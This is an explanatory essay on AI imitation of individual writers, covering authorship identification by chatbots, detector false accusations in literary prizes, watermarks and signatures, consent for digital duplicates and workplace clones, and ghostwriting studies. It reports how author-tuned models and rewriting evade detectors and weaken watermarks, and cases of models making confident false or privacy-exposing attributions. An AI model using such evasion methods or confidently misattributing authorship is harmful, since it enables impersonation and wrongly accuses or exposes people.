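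GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the six newer models that Gupta and Ishihara prompted mostly failed too. Both teams tested simple methods that an ordinary wrongdoer might use. In earlier research that Gupta and Ishihara review, more determined attacks deceived verification software more often. In *The idea of progress in forensic authorship analysis*, Grant (2022) argues that analysts should validate their whole procedure for a type of case rather than a piece of software in general. By that standard, a method that works on ordinary disputed emails needs separate testing on machine imitations.

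The largest gap in this evidence is author-tuned models, which Zeng and Nini also left out. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that tuning nearly eliminated detection by Pangram and GPTZero, but they didn't run authorship verification. Tuning trains a model on the author's own repetitions, so it might well remove the excess variety that made GPT-4o's imitations detectable.

### Naming the writer of a single text

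Verifying authorship requires a suspected author and a set of texts known to be theirs. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading chatbot models only one text and a prompt, with no web search, list of candidates or writing samples.

The researchers first tested how well models could tell whether a machine had written a text. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, the best general models matched specialised detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts when set to flag only 0.01% of English texts written by people. General models have gained this ability recently. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged the prose correctly only 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

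Texts with human ideas and machine prose, like Petrie's own columns, were harder to classify. Fable classified their prose correctly 81% of the time. Some of its errors are debatable, because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a model as machine prose, even when the model had changed only about 2% of the words.

They then asked the models to name human writers. The main test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote each one, so no model could have memorised the answers. Only one of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, handled the reviews, and he had been a programme chair of the conference. Fable named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 49% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. When the researchers gave Fable the conference's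 public list of 3,672 reviewers, its score on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

The models used both content and style to identify authors, and an imitator can copy both. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. It identified a new story by Joyce Carol Oates from her clipped, subjectless sentences and her menacing theme.

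Familiarity mostly explains which writers the models could name. The researchers asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person's name or username from 0 to 3. Fable identified who wrote 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3, but none of those by people it rated 0. Public activity had a similar effect. Fable identified 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but 2% of those by users with none. More computing effort helped most with people who were slightly familiar to the models.

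Fable's stated confidence was also informative. On recent public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of cases. But nobody in this test was trying to pass as someone else.

In another experiment, researchers had Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked it who had written them. Opus claimed to know 166 of the users and had also recognised their real comments. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to the intended user for 74 of these 166 (45%), but for none of the 149 users it neither claimed to know nor had recognised. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so a different judge might be harder to fool. Even so, if a model names Petrie as the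 author of the email, the editor learns that the email resembles her writing, but a competent fraudster would have made sure of that.

A model is also unlikely to identify the stranger if he used a chatbot. Pangram classified 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as machine-written, and the models named the person behind only 1 to 4% of those. The models could often name the company whose model had written a text, and Fable did so for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the editor still wouldn't know who typed the prompt. The main experiments did not include author-tuned text, so they do not show whether a model would mistake it for the author's own.

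### The cost to anonymity

People who have written the most in public are the easiest to identify, whether or not they have done anything wrong. If Petrie sent the newspaper's owners an unsigned complaint about her editor, a model familiar with her columns might name her, but the stranger, who has published nothing, would stay anonymous. Desai and colleagues worry that models could identify reviewers who reject a powerful colleague's paper, whistleblowers, and survivors of abuse.

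Those writers have few defences. Deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them. Having a model rewrite the text helps, but how much varies. On one set of private reviews, rewriting cut Opus's success at identifying the author from about 41% to 15%. But for 34 stories by authors Opus knew very well, it named the right author for 32 before rewriting and still did so for 27 or 28 afterwards. The models rarely refused to answer. Fable and Opus declined under 2% of requests made through the programming interface that software developers use. Fable refused far more often through Anthropic's coding tool, declining 323 of 1,258 requests, which suggests that companies could make refusals much more common if they chose to.

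### False accusations

A detector can also harm someone who wrote every word themselves. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and readers accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of using AI. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram found at least some AI use in his story and in two other winners' stories. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Granta put Nazir's story to Claude, whose response described it as "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Nazir insisted that the work was his own.

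The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, declined to use detectors, citing concerns about consent and ownership if unpublished fiction were uploaded (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). The foundation interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). Nazir won the overall prize eight days later (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). Granta stopped publishing the winners. The foundation postponed the next competition until January 2027 to review its safeguards (The Lagos Review, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*).

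Desai and colleagues write that Granta was "not naive, but just a few months early" in consulting a chatbot. Their results support using a chatbot for a first opinion now, but they don't show that Claude was right about this story in May.

A similar dispute followed in October, when The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Its author, Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, denied using AI. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the organisers interviewed him, examined his drafts and their metadata, and upheld the award. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the investigators established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. The organisers will now require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers. The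 Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. By contrast, the Prix Goncourt investigated the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien in September and dropped his novel from its longlist, though he also denied using AI.

Likelihood ratios help show what the two sides disagree about. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags 0.01% of human ones, a flag is 9,700 times as likely for a machine text as for a human one, which is stronger than most evidence. But the 0.01% was measured on a general mixture of essays, news, reviews and fiction. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of literary stories by writers from Harare or Port of Spain, the ratio for those stories would drop to 97. The true rate for such writers could be between 0.01% and 1%, or outside that range.

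Kejera argues that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that the accusations against Black writers were racist. Good evidence, including a 2023 study by a Stanford researcher, shows bias in older detectors, but that study predates Pangram. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. Bias can also affect whose stories people choose to check.

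Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can wrongly flag some writers when it screens many texts. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people, but its true error rate could still be about one in 3,000. At that rate, screening all of the more than 7,800 stories submitted to the Commonwealth prize would wrongly flag two or three writers.

Drafts and timestamps are evidence of how a particular text was written, which a detector can't supply, and a writer can answer questions about them. They aren't proof either, since a determined cheat could type out a generated story over several evenings.

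Autistic writers have also reported frequent false accusations of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. Because the detector flagged short posts more often, they also cut every post to 300 words, and the figures were then 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant, but it amounts to four or five posts in a thousand. The researchers could not confirm who was autistic or rule out that some of the later posts were machine-written.

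OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a model several generations older than ChatGPT. The study is therefore little evidence of how Pangram would perform on autistic people's writing, but it is a reason to test current detectors on it. It also shows that an average error rate can hide a higher one for a particular group.

### What signatures and watermarks can prove

Evidence from style can only show that a person probably wrote a text, because a person's habits vary and other people can copy them. A digital signature relies on a secret instead. Petrie's software would hold a private key, a long secret number, and she would give her editor a matching public key. When she sends a message, her software combines the private key with the exact text to produce a code, which the editor's software checks with the public key. If anyone changes even one digit of the account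 number, the check fails. Someone without the private key has no practical way to produce a valid code, however well they imitate her.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key released exactly this text. It doesn't prove that Petrie composed it, since she could sign a column that a model had written. But impersonation depends on whether she wrote or approved the text, and a signature is direct evidence of approval. That evidence is weaker if someone else could have used the key. Birks had his wife's phone, and a killer in his position could have signed her messages too. An unsigned message is suspicious only if Petrie always signs, so she and her editor would have to agree that he will ignore any unsigned request about money.

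A watermark marks the output of a model. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, then slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and compare the total with chance:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the number of tokens, g is the number from the favoured half, and z measures how far g is above the number expected by chance. In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, g should be around 100. If g is 140, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts.

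That error rate follows from the secret key, so it should be about the same for a Zimbabwean novelist, an autistic student and Petrie, an advantage that style-based detectors lack. But a watermark works only if the company running the model adds it, and anyone running a model on their own computer can leave it out. Heavy rewriting also weakens it, so its absence does not show that a person wrote the text. Chambers and Kelley note that OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool, and cite a 2024 statement in which the company worried about stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers.

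Even a perfect watermark would not answer the editor's question, because the same mark could appear in a column that Petrie drafted with a model and in the stranger's email. Only her digital signature would distinguish the two. After her death, anyone with the key could keep signing as her until her family or the newspaper cancelled the key.

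## What consent covers and when it is needed

Suppose Joan Petrie's editor asks whether the newspaper may "use her columns for AI", and she says yes, thinking of a search tool for the archive. A year later the paper launches an AI feature called "Advice from Joan Petrie" and cites her reply as consent. She did consent to something, but the editor's question combined at least six permissions, and a person can sensibly give some and refuse others.

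| Permission | What it would allow | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To train on the texts | Tuning a model on her thousand columns | Whether the model may write as her or only, say, suggest headlines |
| To generate in the voice | Producing drafts that sound like her | Whether anyone outside the office may read them |
| To attach the name | Calling the service "Advice from Joan Petrie" | Whether its answers may go beyond what she has published |
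| To state new opinions | Answering a question about a savings account launched last week | Whether the answer may go out before she has read it |
| To publish or sell | Charging subscribers for the answers | In which products, and for how long |
| To continue after death | Running the service when she can no longer object | Who may change it or switch it off |

A person can consent to the use in one row without consenting to those in the others. Rebind's scholars lend their names to commentary that the service quotes word for word, without any imitation. Petrie might let a colleague generate drafts from a few pasted columns and still refuse to have a model tuned on her archive.

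One use also tends to lead to another. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications to help with drafts. He liked the results so much that he let it talk to Circle's 1,000-plus employees. Allaire could make both decisions himself because the voice was his. If the company had built the agent with his permission to use it only for drafting, it would have needed to ask him again before letting the agent answer staff.

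Permission to state new opinions is the hardest to give in advance. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) points out that a replica may speak on topics the person never addressed and answer questions they never anticipated. Petrie can read a column before she approves it, but she can't read all of the service's answers in advance. She could limit it to subjects she has already written about, or insist on checking each answer, which would make the service slow.

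### Withdrawing consent

How easily Petrie can withdraw her consent depends on what she agreed to. The paper can take her name off the service in an afternoon, or close the service. If the paper holds the only copy of a model tuned on her columns, it can delete that too. Once it has given a copy to a contractor or posted the adapter online, deleting its own copy doesn't remove the others, and a contract with Petrie doesn't bind a stranger who has downloaded the file.

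Binker Cosen finds further obstacles on consumer platforms that replicate people's speech, appearance or manner. A user may want to keep the replica but stop the company from training other models on their material, and many platforms require them to accept both or leave. Deletion usually means deleting the replica in the user's account. It may not remove what the company's other models have already learned from the same material. Users can't inspect those models, so when they withdraw consent they have to rely on the company's word that it has complied.

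*Clones in the Machine* (Brooke, 2025), a critique of digital cloning in academic research, proposes "dynamic consent", which generally means that people can revisit their choices as a project changes. This would help with the editor's vague question, because the newspaper would have to ask Petrie again before each new use. But dynamic consent can't recall a copy that has already been made, so Petrie would do better to restrict the permissions that are hardest to reverse, for instance by letting the newspaper search her archive but not tune a model on it.

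Anyone with a person's writing can use a capable open model to imitate it, whatever that person later decides about consent. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue in a position paper, *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, that nobody can now lock these models down because companies have already published their parameters. This is their reply to people who expect defences to catch up with this technology as they have with others.

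### Conditions for a digital duplicate

Philosophers discuss such models under the name "digital duplicates", meaning partial digital copies of real people. In 2024 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed five conditions for using one, which Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, summarise:

- The person consents.
- The duplicate does at least some good.
- People who deal with it know what it is.
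- Its makers take steps to prevent foreseeable harm.
- Nobody uses it where the real person ought to be present.

Danaher and Nyholm ask for informed consent. The person should know who is copying them and why, should be able to try the duplicate before its release, and should be free to withdraw later. They suspect that harm prevention is the hardest condition to meet, because digital copies spread easily. In the Pondering AI podcast episode *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, Danaher stresses this difficulty and declines to be duplicated.

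Danaher and Nyholm offer the five conditions as sufficient, so a duplicate that meets them all is permissible, but one that fails a condition isn't automatically wrong. Fenwick and Jurcys are stricter and advise against duplication whenever a condition fails. "Advice from Joan Petrie" is labelled and probably useful but lacks her consent, so Fenwick and Jurcys would advise against it. On Danaher and Nyholm's view, somebody still has to show that the missing consent wrongs her.

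A later proposal makes the role of consent less fixed. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of 23 that includes Nyholm, starts from harm and proportionality. It adds four supporting values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each may differ between, say, medicine and entertainment. This flexibility gives Petrie less protection than a plain right to refuse, since the newspaper could argue that her permission counts for little in a harmless advice service. There are three arguments that it counts for more.

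### Putting words in her mouth

1. Petrie has a serious interest in deciding which statements people attribute to her, because her reputation depends on them.
2. A model that answers new questions in her voice and under her name leads people to attribute to her statements she never made.
3. She has not agreed to this.
4. So whoever runs the model wrongs her, even if the statements are sensible and cost her nothing.

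Iofinova and colleagues tuned a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on the emails of two Enron employees and asked for a letter confessing to petty theft from a friend. One of the letters included the line, "I'm not doing it because I need it, but because I'm a thief." Iofinova and colleagues are mainly concerned with fraud and bullying, but they argue that the person whose style is imitated is a victim as well as the recipient, and currently has few means of redress. That person needn't be a prolific writer. They cite an experiment with models tuned on about 75 emails each, in which human judges took more than half of the generated messages for genuine even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious.

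A publisher can object that labelled pastiche deceives nobody. Subscribers to "Advice from Joan Petrie" read that software writes the answers, so they don't believe she wrote them. Premise 2 therefore seems false.

But the label only tells subscribers who composed the answer, not whether Petrie agrees with it, and her name is worth putting on the service only if subscribers suppose that she probably would. If the software recommends a loan she would hate, a subscriber who has read the label carefully can still think she would approve of it. Such mistakes may be common. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that, across 164 outcomes, chatbots that each had extensive information about one person predicted that person's responses only slightly better than a generic chatbot persona did. Petrie has published her opinion of credit cards many times, so it is easier to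 predict than most things about most people, but the same isn't true of her opinion of a new pension product.

This reply works only where a name or an unmistakable voice connects the opinion to Petrie. The blogger's unsigned post on pension fees attributes nothing to her, so on this argument she has no complaint about it. A more explicit label, such as "Petrie has not seen or approved this answer", would also help the newspaper by correcting most of the false beliefs, though the newspaper might sell fewer subscriptions.

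### Taking the value of her work

The complaint about labour doesn't depend on anyone's name.

1. Readers want columns in Petrie's voice because of the work she has put into it for twenty years.
2. A model tuned on her columns owes its ability to supply that voice to the same work.
3. The model's owner sells the results to people who would otherwise have paid her.
4. It is unfair to use someone's work to compete with her without her agreement or any payment.
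5. So the owner wrongs her.

The obvious objection is that all writers learn by imitation. Petrie presumably picked up her dryness from another writer, whom she never paid for it. If a manner belonged to whoever used it first, later writers would need permission to use short sentences. Competition doesn't wrong her either, since a cheaper columnist who wins over her readers has done nothing unfair.

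Petrie's defender can accept all of this and still object to what the owner does with her texts. A young columnist who studies Petrie also draws on other reading and their own experience, and usually ends up sounding like someone else. An author-tuned model is made to keep writing like Petrie, in any quantity. It is also far cheaper than a human imitator, which makes it much more likely that people will use it as a substitute for her, though the low cost doesn't itself make that unfair.

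The two sides disagree mainly about whether training a model on someone's columns is morally like reading them. If it is, premise 4 implies that the young columnist also acts wrongly, and the argument proves too much. If training is closer to using someone's tools without asking, the argument holds. The tools comparison fits better when a model is built for a narrow purpose, all its texts come from one living writer, and its output competes with hers. It fits much less well when a general model is trained on her work along with that of millions of others. Premise 3 also needs evidence about income, which blind preference tests don't provide.

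A related dispute is about whether duplicates reduce a person's value more broadly. Danaher and Nyholm suggested that they do, other things being equal, because they make people less scarce. *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) concludes that this thesis has no support. In his reply to critics, *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024), Nyholm says the original question was about people both as unique individuals and as scarce resources. The labour argument needs only the part about resources, because the price of a Petrie column could fall without Petrie mattering any less to her friends.

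Fenwick and Jurcys report Miyahara and Shimizu's criticism that the five conditions overlook the loss of value when someone clones a rare talent. The philosopher Benjamin Lange extends the discussion to the limits groups face in maintaining their size, cohesion and function. This raises a worry about Petrie's successors, because a newspaper that could keep publishing columns in the voice of every departed columnist would have less reason to hire new ones.

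### Saying what she chose not to say

Petrie quotes her father on debt, but suppose she has never told readers whether he went bankrupt. A subscriber asks the service.

1. People control what others know about them partly by staying silent.
2. A model with access to everything Petrie has published can answer a question she has avoided, either by combining scattered details or by guessing.
3. The answer comes in her manner and in the first person, so readers may take it as something she has disclosed.
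4. If it is right, it reveals what she withheld. If it is wrong, she must either let it stand or correct it by telling the truth she wanted to keep private.
5. So running the service without her agreement takes away a choice that was hers.

The newspaper can answer that the texts were public. Any patient reader could have compared a column from 2009 with one from 2021 and drawn the same conclusion. Biographers make such comparisons without asking permission.

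That answers part of the argument well. A reader who asks a model what Petrie's columns imply about her father is doing a kind of biography, and Petrie has no veto over that. But a biographer presents an inference as an inference, gives the evidence and takes responsibility for it. The service might output "my father lost the shop in 1983" without qualification, even though nobody wrote or checked that claim. The answer also does not hold when the model's sources include private emails.

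The study of 164 outcomes suggests that a chatbot will often answer a private question with a confident guess. This supports the claim that models misrepresent people and weakens the claim that they expose them. The newspaper could prevent much of this guessing by making the service decline questions about Petrie's life.

### A student and a parodist

A student writes a fishing story in Hemingway's style for a class, perhaps with a chatbot's help. The title page labels it an imitation, nobody pays for it, and it attributes no opinions to him. Hemingway has no complaint under any of the three arguments. A rule requiring permission to imitate any style would forbid this exercise, which is a good reason to reject such a rule.

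Parody is a harder case because a parodist may use the target's name, invent opinions for them and charge for the result. Targets would often refuse permission, and if their refusal were binding, powerful people could veto ridicule. So consent can't always be necessary. Parody is excusable because readers who get the joke don't attribute the invented opinions to the target, so premise 2 of the argument about words in someone's mouth fails.

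Language models make it harder to rely on readers recognizing a parody. Iofinova and colleagues recall DeepDrumpf, a satirical Twitter bot that a postdoctoral researcher at MIT created in 2016 to imitate Donald Trump. Some people worried about the resemblance, but nobody could steer the bot with prompts, and it was incoherent enough that readers could tell it was a parody. A current model can write a plausible statement on any subject, so a parodist now has to exaggerate on purpose or say plainly that the text is a parody. Parody is also a weaker excuse when the target is a classmate. Ridiculing a president serves public debate, while circulating a fake confession around a school is bullying even if most pupils know it's fake.

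### The employee who leaves

On 30 March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a researcher in Shanghai, released colleague.skill, a tool that turns a co-worker's chat logs, emails and documents into instructions for an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks such as editing files. He built the first version in four hours, according to *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026). Hou also describes a gaming media company in Shandong that made a digital double of an employee who had resigned and who consented to the double. The double introduced itself to staff as a former employee's avatar, answered routine questions and prepared presentations. An anonymous source at the company admitted that it was not as smart as the man.

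*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes one file about how a person works and another about how they communicate. A company can load either file alone. An engineer's work file might list the checks to make on new code, starting with authentication and the handling of sensitive data. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the result is a faithful model of the person. But their design shows that a company has no technical need to keep a colleague's voice in order to keep their expertise, so it should have to give a separate justification for taking the voice.

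Employment contracts commonly give the employer ownership of work products. This weakens the labour argument, because wages have already paid for the reports and emails, though they may not have paid for a replacement for the employee who wrote them. Hou reports that Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, distinguishes work-related data, which a company may own, from the abilities an employee has built up over years. Yu Zehui, a lawyer quoted by Luo, Tang and Han in *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, says that a clause about work products doesn't automatically let an employer train AI on someone's personality traits indefinitely. Andrew Bratt, an employment lawyer at Gowling WLG, writes that the law has not yet settled whether former employees could object that continued use of their digital twin exploits their professional persona. He advises employers to agree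 on ownership, permitted use and rights after departure before a dispute arises.

The other two arguments are stronger after someone has left. Colleagues may go on receiving advice in the manner of a former employee who is no longer there to correct it. Zheng Jianan, a product manager interviewed by Hou, calls such a clone a static snapshot of a person who continues to learn, so an engineer who has since abandoned a procedure would still appear to recommend it.

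Consent also means less when someone could lose their job for refusing. Hou writes that some companies routinely require current employees to submit skill files. Within days of colleague.skill's success, the developer Deng Xiaoxian released a counter-tool that rewrites such files to look professional but omit the useful knowledge. It drew more than four million views within four days, according to Luo and colleagues. This popularity suggests that many workers doubt they could refuse.

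Former employees also can't easily find out whether their voice is still used after they leave. Luo and colleagues describe a video editor, under the pseudonym Li Yao, whose old employer was still using a clone of her spoken voice in advertisements nearly a year after she resigned. She learned of it from former colleagues. Someone whose written voice is still used only in internal messages might never find out. Under a fairer arrangement, employers would ask for consent separately from the employment contract. The arrangement would cover know-how by default and voice only by express agreement, and it would expire on a fixed date.

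### Other people's words in an archive

Petrie's columns are her own, but her email archive also contains messages from readers about their debts, and her replies quote those messages. If she trains a drafting assistant on the archive, her consent covers only her half of each exchange.

Removing quoted messages protects other people's privacy less than it seems to, because Petrie's own words can also reveal their secrets, as in "I'm sorry the bank took the house, Tom." Software can remove names, but people in a small town may still recognise the story. A retrieval system may even repeat the whole email, and a tuned model sometimes reproduces a passage.

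Requiring permission from every correspondent would be excessive for a private assistant, because people already reread old emails before writing new ones without asking their correspondents. A drafting tool that only Petrie sees, on her own computer, is much like rereading. A service that answers the public from the same archive is closer to publishing her letters, and the people in them have a claim to be asked or left out. On this reasoning, Allaire's agent raised a new question of consent when it began talking to his staff, because its training material included internal communications. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem in the version of their tool that models personal relationships. They say it needs stronger assumptions about consent, and files that stay on the user's own machine and that the user can delete.

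Sometimes the person who gives permission wrote very little of the archive. CCW Digital's *LLMs are Hungry– For Failed Companies' Slack Chats* describes SimpleClosure, a start-up that trades in the data of companies that have shut down, some of which goes to train AI models. A founder can agree to the sale on behalf of all the employees, who wrote the messages for one another. Researchers rely on a similar archive, Enron's email, which became public through a government investigation and not because the employees agreed. Iofinova and colleagues know of no other large public collection of email.

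### Asking first or waiting for an objection

An opt-in rule lets a publisher build a model of someone only after they say yes, while an opt-out rule lets it go ahead until they say no. Grammarly offered an opt-out to the experts its tool named. The two rules give different results because many people never receive the question, don't understand it or don't answer.

Imagine a publisher with 100 columnists, of whom 30 would agree to a model of their writing and 70 would refuse, but half of each group never open the email asking them. Under opt-in, the publisher builds 15 models, all with consent, and misses 15 more that columnists would have agreed to. Under opt-out, it builds 65, of which 35 imitate people who would have refused. Which rule is better depends on which mistake is worse. The publisher can ask the columnists it missed again next month, but it may never be able to recall a model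 that others have copied. That favours opt-in, especially for tuning, attaching names and stating new opinions.

Fenwick and Jurcys support the same default for a different reason. They regard personal data as part of a person's identity and argue that it should be inaccessible unless the person opts in. They also argue that if a company makes a replica of someone, that person should own it. Ownership goes further than the case for opt-in requires, and it doesn't fit a shared archive well, because several people could claim the same email.

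A paid licence is an opt-in with a fee. It answers the labour argument directly, and a buyer who has to pay for each permission has a reason to spell each one out. But paying Petrie doesn't make the software's output her opinion, and it doesn't compensate Tom for the story about his house. The price may also be unfair if the buyer is the newspaper that commissions her weekly column. Because nobody knows in advance what a model will earn, a share of the income might serve her better than a single payment. Luo and colleagues report that Wang Tianyu, a labour law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, supports exploring a similar arrangement for employees, "data dividends" that would give workers part of the value their skills generate.

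The best argument for opt-out is that a company training a general model on text by millions of people can't negotiate with each of them, and any one writer contributes very little to the result. An opt-out or a collective licence may be a reasonable compromise there. The argument doesn't apply to a model of one named columnist, because her publisher has only one person to ask and already knows how to contact her.

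## Authorship and ghostwriting when the voice is one's own, above all in scholarship

When Joan Petrie uses a language model that imitates her writing to draft a column, she needs no one's permission, because the voice is her own. Her subscribers may still object if they find out. They pay for a column "by Joan Petrie", and whether she has misled them depends on what they take those words to mean.

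### What "author" can mean

Someone can count as the author of a text because they chose its words, had its ideas, answer for it or get the credit. In a handwritten letter, one person usually does all four. Ghostwriting divides these roles between two people, and using a model tuned on an author's writing divides them differently.

| What an author does | With a human ghostwriter | With a model tuned on one's own writing |
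|---|---|---|
| Chooses the words | The ghostwriter | The software, following patterns in the named author's earlier texts |
| Has the ideas | Usually the named author, though the ghostwriter may add some | The named author, as far as the prompt supplies them, with the rest coming from old texts or general training |
| Answers for the text | The named author in public, and the ghostwriter to the client | The named author alone |
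| Gets the credit | The named author, because the ghostwriter agreed to give it up | The named author, with nobody else to give it up |

Petrie supplies her own three points and edits the draft, so most of the ideas are hers and she is responsible for the whole column. She doesn't choose most of the words, but they follow habits she built up over twenty years, so she has a somewhat better claim to them than a client has to a ghostwriter's sentences.

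Petrie is in a worse position to answer for the text than if she had used a ghostwriter. A ghostwriter who notices that she has misunderstood a pension rule can call her or refuse to write the paragraph, and has a professional reputation to protect. A model may point out the mistake or repeat it fluently, and it loses nothing either way. Petrie therefore has to do all the checking that a good ghostwriter would have shared.

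Leaving a human ghostwriter uncredited may be unfair to the ghostwriter and dishonest towards readers. If a model has no interest in recognition, only the concern about honesty remains. A subscriber who admires Petrie for a sentence that a model wrote has a false belief about her, though that may not matter much if the subscriber reads her for mortgage advice.

### Signing a text that doesn't feel like one's own

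Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) tested whether people put their names to machine-written text they don't regard as theirs in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In July 2022, 30 people answered 18 written prompts, such as a request to describe themselves, and uploaded five of their older texts. For half of them, the researchers tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on this material. The other half received text from an untuned GPT-3 but believed it was personalised too.

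Each participant then produced four postcards to a friend from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves. For another, they could change up to 30 words of the model's draft. For a third, they chose among three drafts, and for the fourth, they were given a draft they could not change. They posted all four on a blog-style website, where they could type anything in the author field.

The researchers asked participants who each postcard should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI". Participants placed all three kinds of AI postcard much closer to "AI" than the one they had written themselves. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this gap between private judgement and public declaration the AI ghostwriter effect. Seventeen participants thought nobody should have to label text written with AI help, and one of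 them described the AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say".

Tuning made no measurable difference to people's sense of ownership, but the evidence that it has no effect is weak. The study had only 30 participants, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by a factor of just 2.4. The tuning was also light. On a measure of word similarity with a maximum of 1, the tuned postcards scored 0.77 against the participants' own writing and the untuned ones 0.72. A model tuned on a thousand of Petrie's columns should come much closer to her writing, and she might feel differently about what it produced. Participants did feel more ownership when they felt more in control of the content, which suggests that her three points and her edits matter more to her than the resemblance.

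In December 2022 the researchers ran a second study with 96 people. Each received two postcards written by GPT-3, one presented as the work of an AI and the other as the work of a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time participants picked the author from a list that included the AI, Sasha and their own name. Seventy-one credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the postcard they believed an AI had written.

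Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit a machine less readily than a person, but their evidence is weaker than their statistics suggest. In their study, 79 people credited the human, Sasha, and 71 credited the AI. They report a value of 31.92 on McNemar's test, which compares the people who credited only Sasha with those who credited only the AI. Because the totals differ by eight, that value can't exceed 8² / 8, or 8. The gap may still be real, but the published counts aren't enough to establish it.

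The difference between the two studies is much larger. At most seven of 30 people named the AI in a blank field, while 71 of 96 did so when it was an option on a list. The studies differed in other ways, so the list may not explain the whole change. But many people in the first study probably left the AI out because they didn't think of it as something one puts in an author field, not because they were hiding it. Both studies used postcards about a trip that nobody had taken, and both took place just as ChatGPT was arriving. The researchers suspect that people with more at stake would be less willing to credit the AI.

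### How other people assign credit and blame

Petrie's own sense of ownership won't determine how others judge her. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore, run between July and September 2023. Each participant read one version of a story about a fictional blogger called Robin, who wrote a post by hand, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. In every version Robin skimmed the post and published it, and it then either helped many people or harmed them with disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

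The table gives differences in average ratings, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant.

| Country | Extra credit for the tuned model over the standard one | Extra credit for writing by hand over the tuned model | Extra blame for the tuned model over the standard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 14.3* | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| United States | 17.6* | 7.2 | −2.7 |
| China | 5.1 | 6.7 | 5.3* |
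| Singapore | 17.6* | No usable data | 3.7 |

Robin did no more work on the post with the tuned model than with the standard one, so the extra credit must come from Robin's earlier writing. Several participants gave that reason when asked to explain their ratings. With the standard model, some complained that Robin had contributed little effort or creativity.

Earp and colleagues describe credit for the tuned model as statistically indistinguishable from credit for writing by hand, but Robin received four to seven points less for using the tuned model in all three countries with usable data. The groups were small enough that the true penalty could exceed ten points. In Singapore, a programming error showed the handwriting group information about language models, so the researchers dropped that group's ratings.

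Blame, by contrast, depended little on the type of model, and the small effect in China was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing by hand. An American participant explained the general view: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

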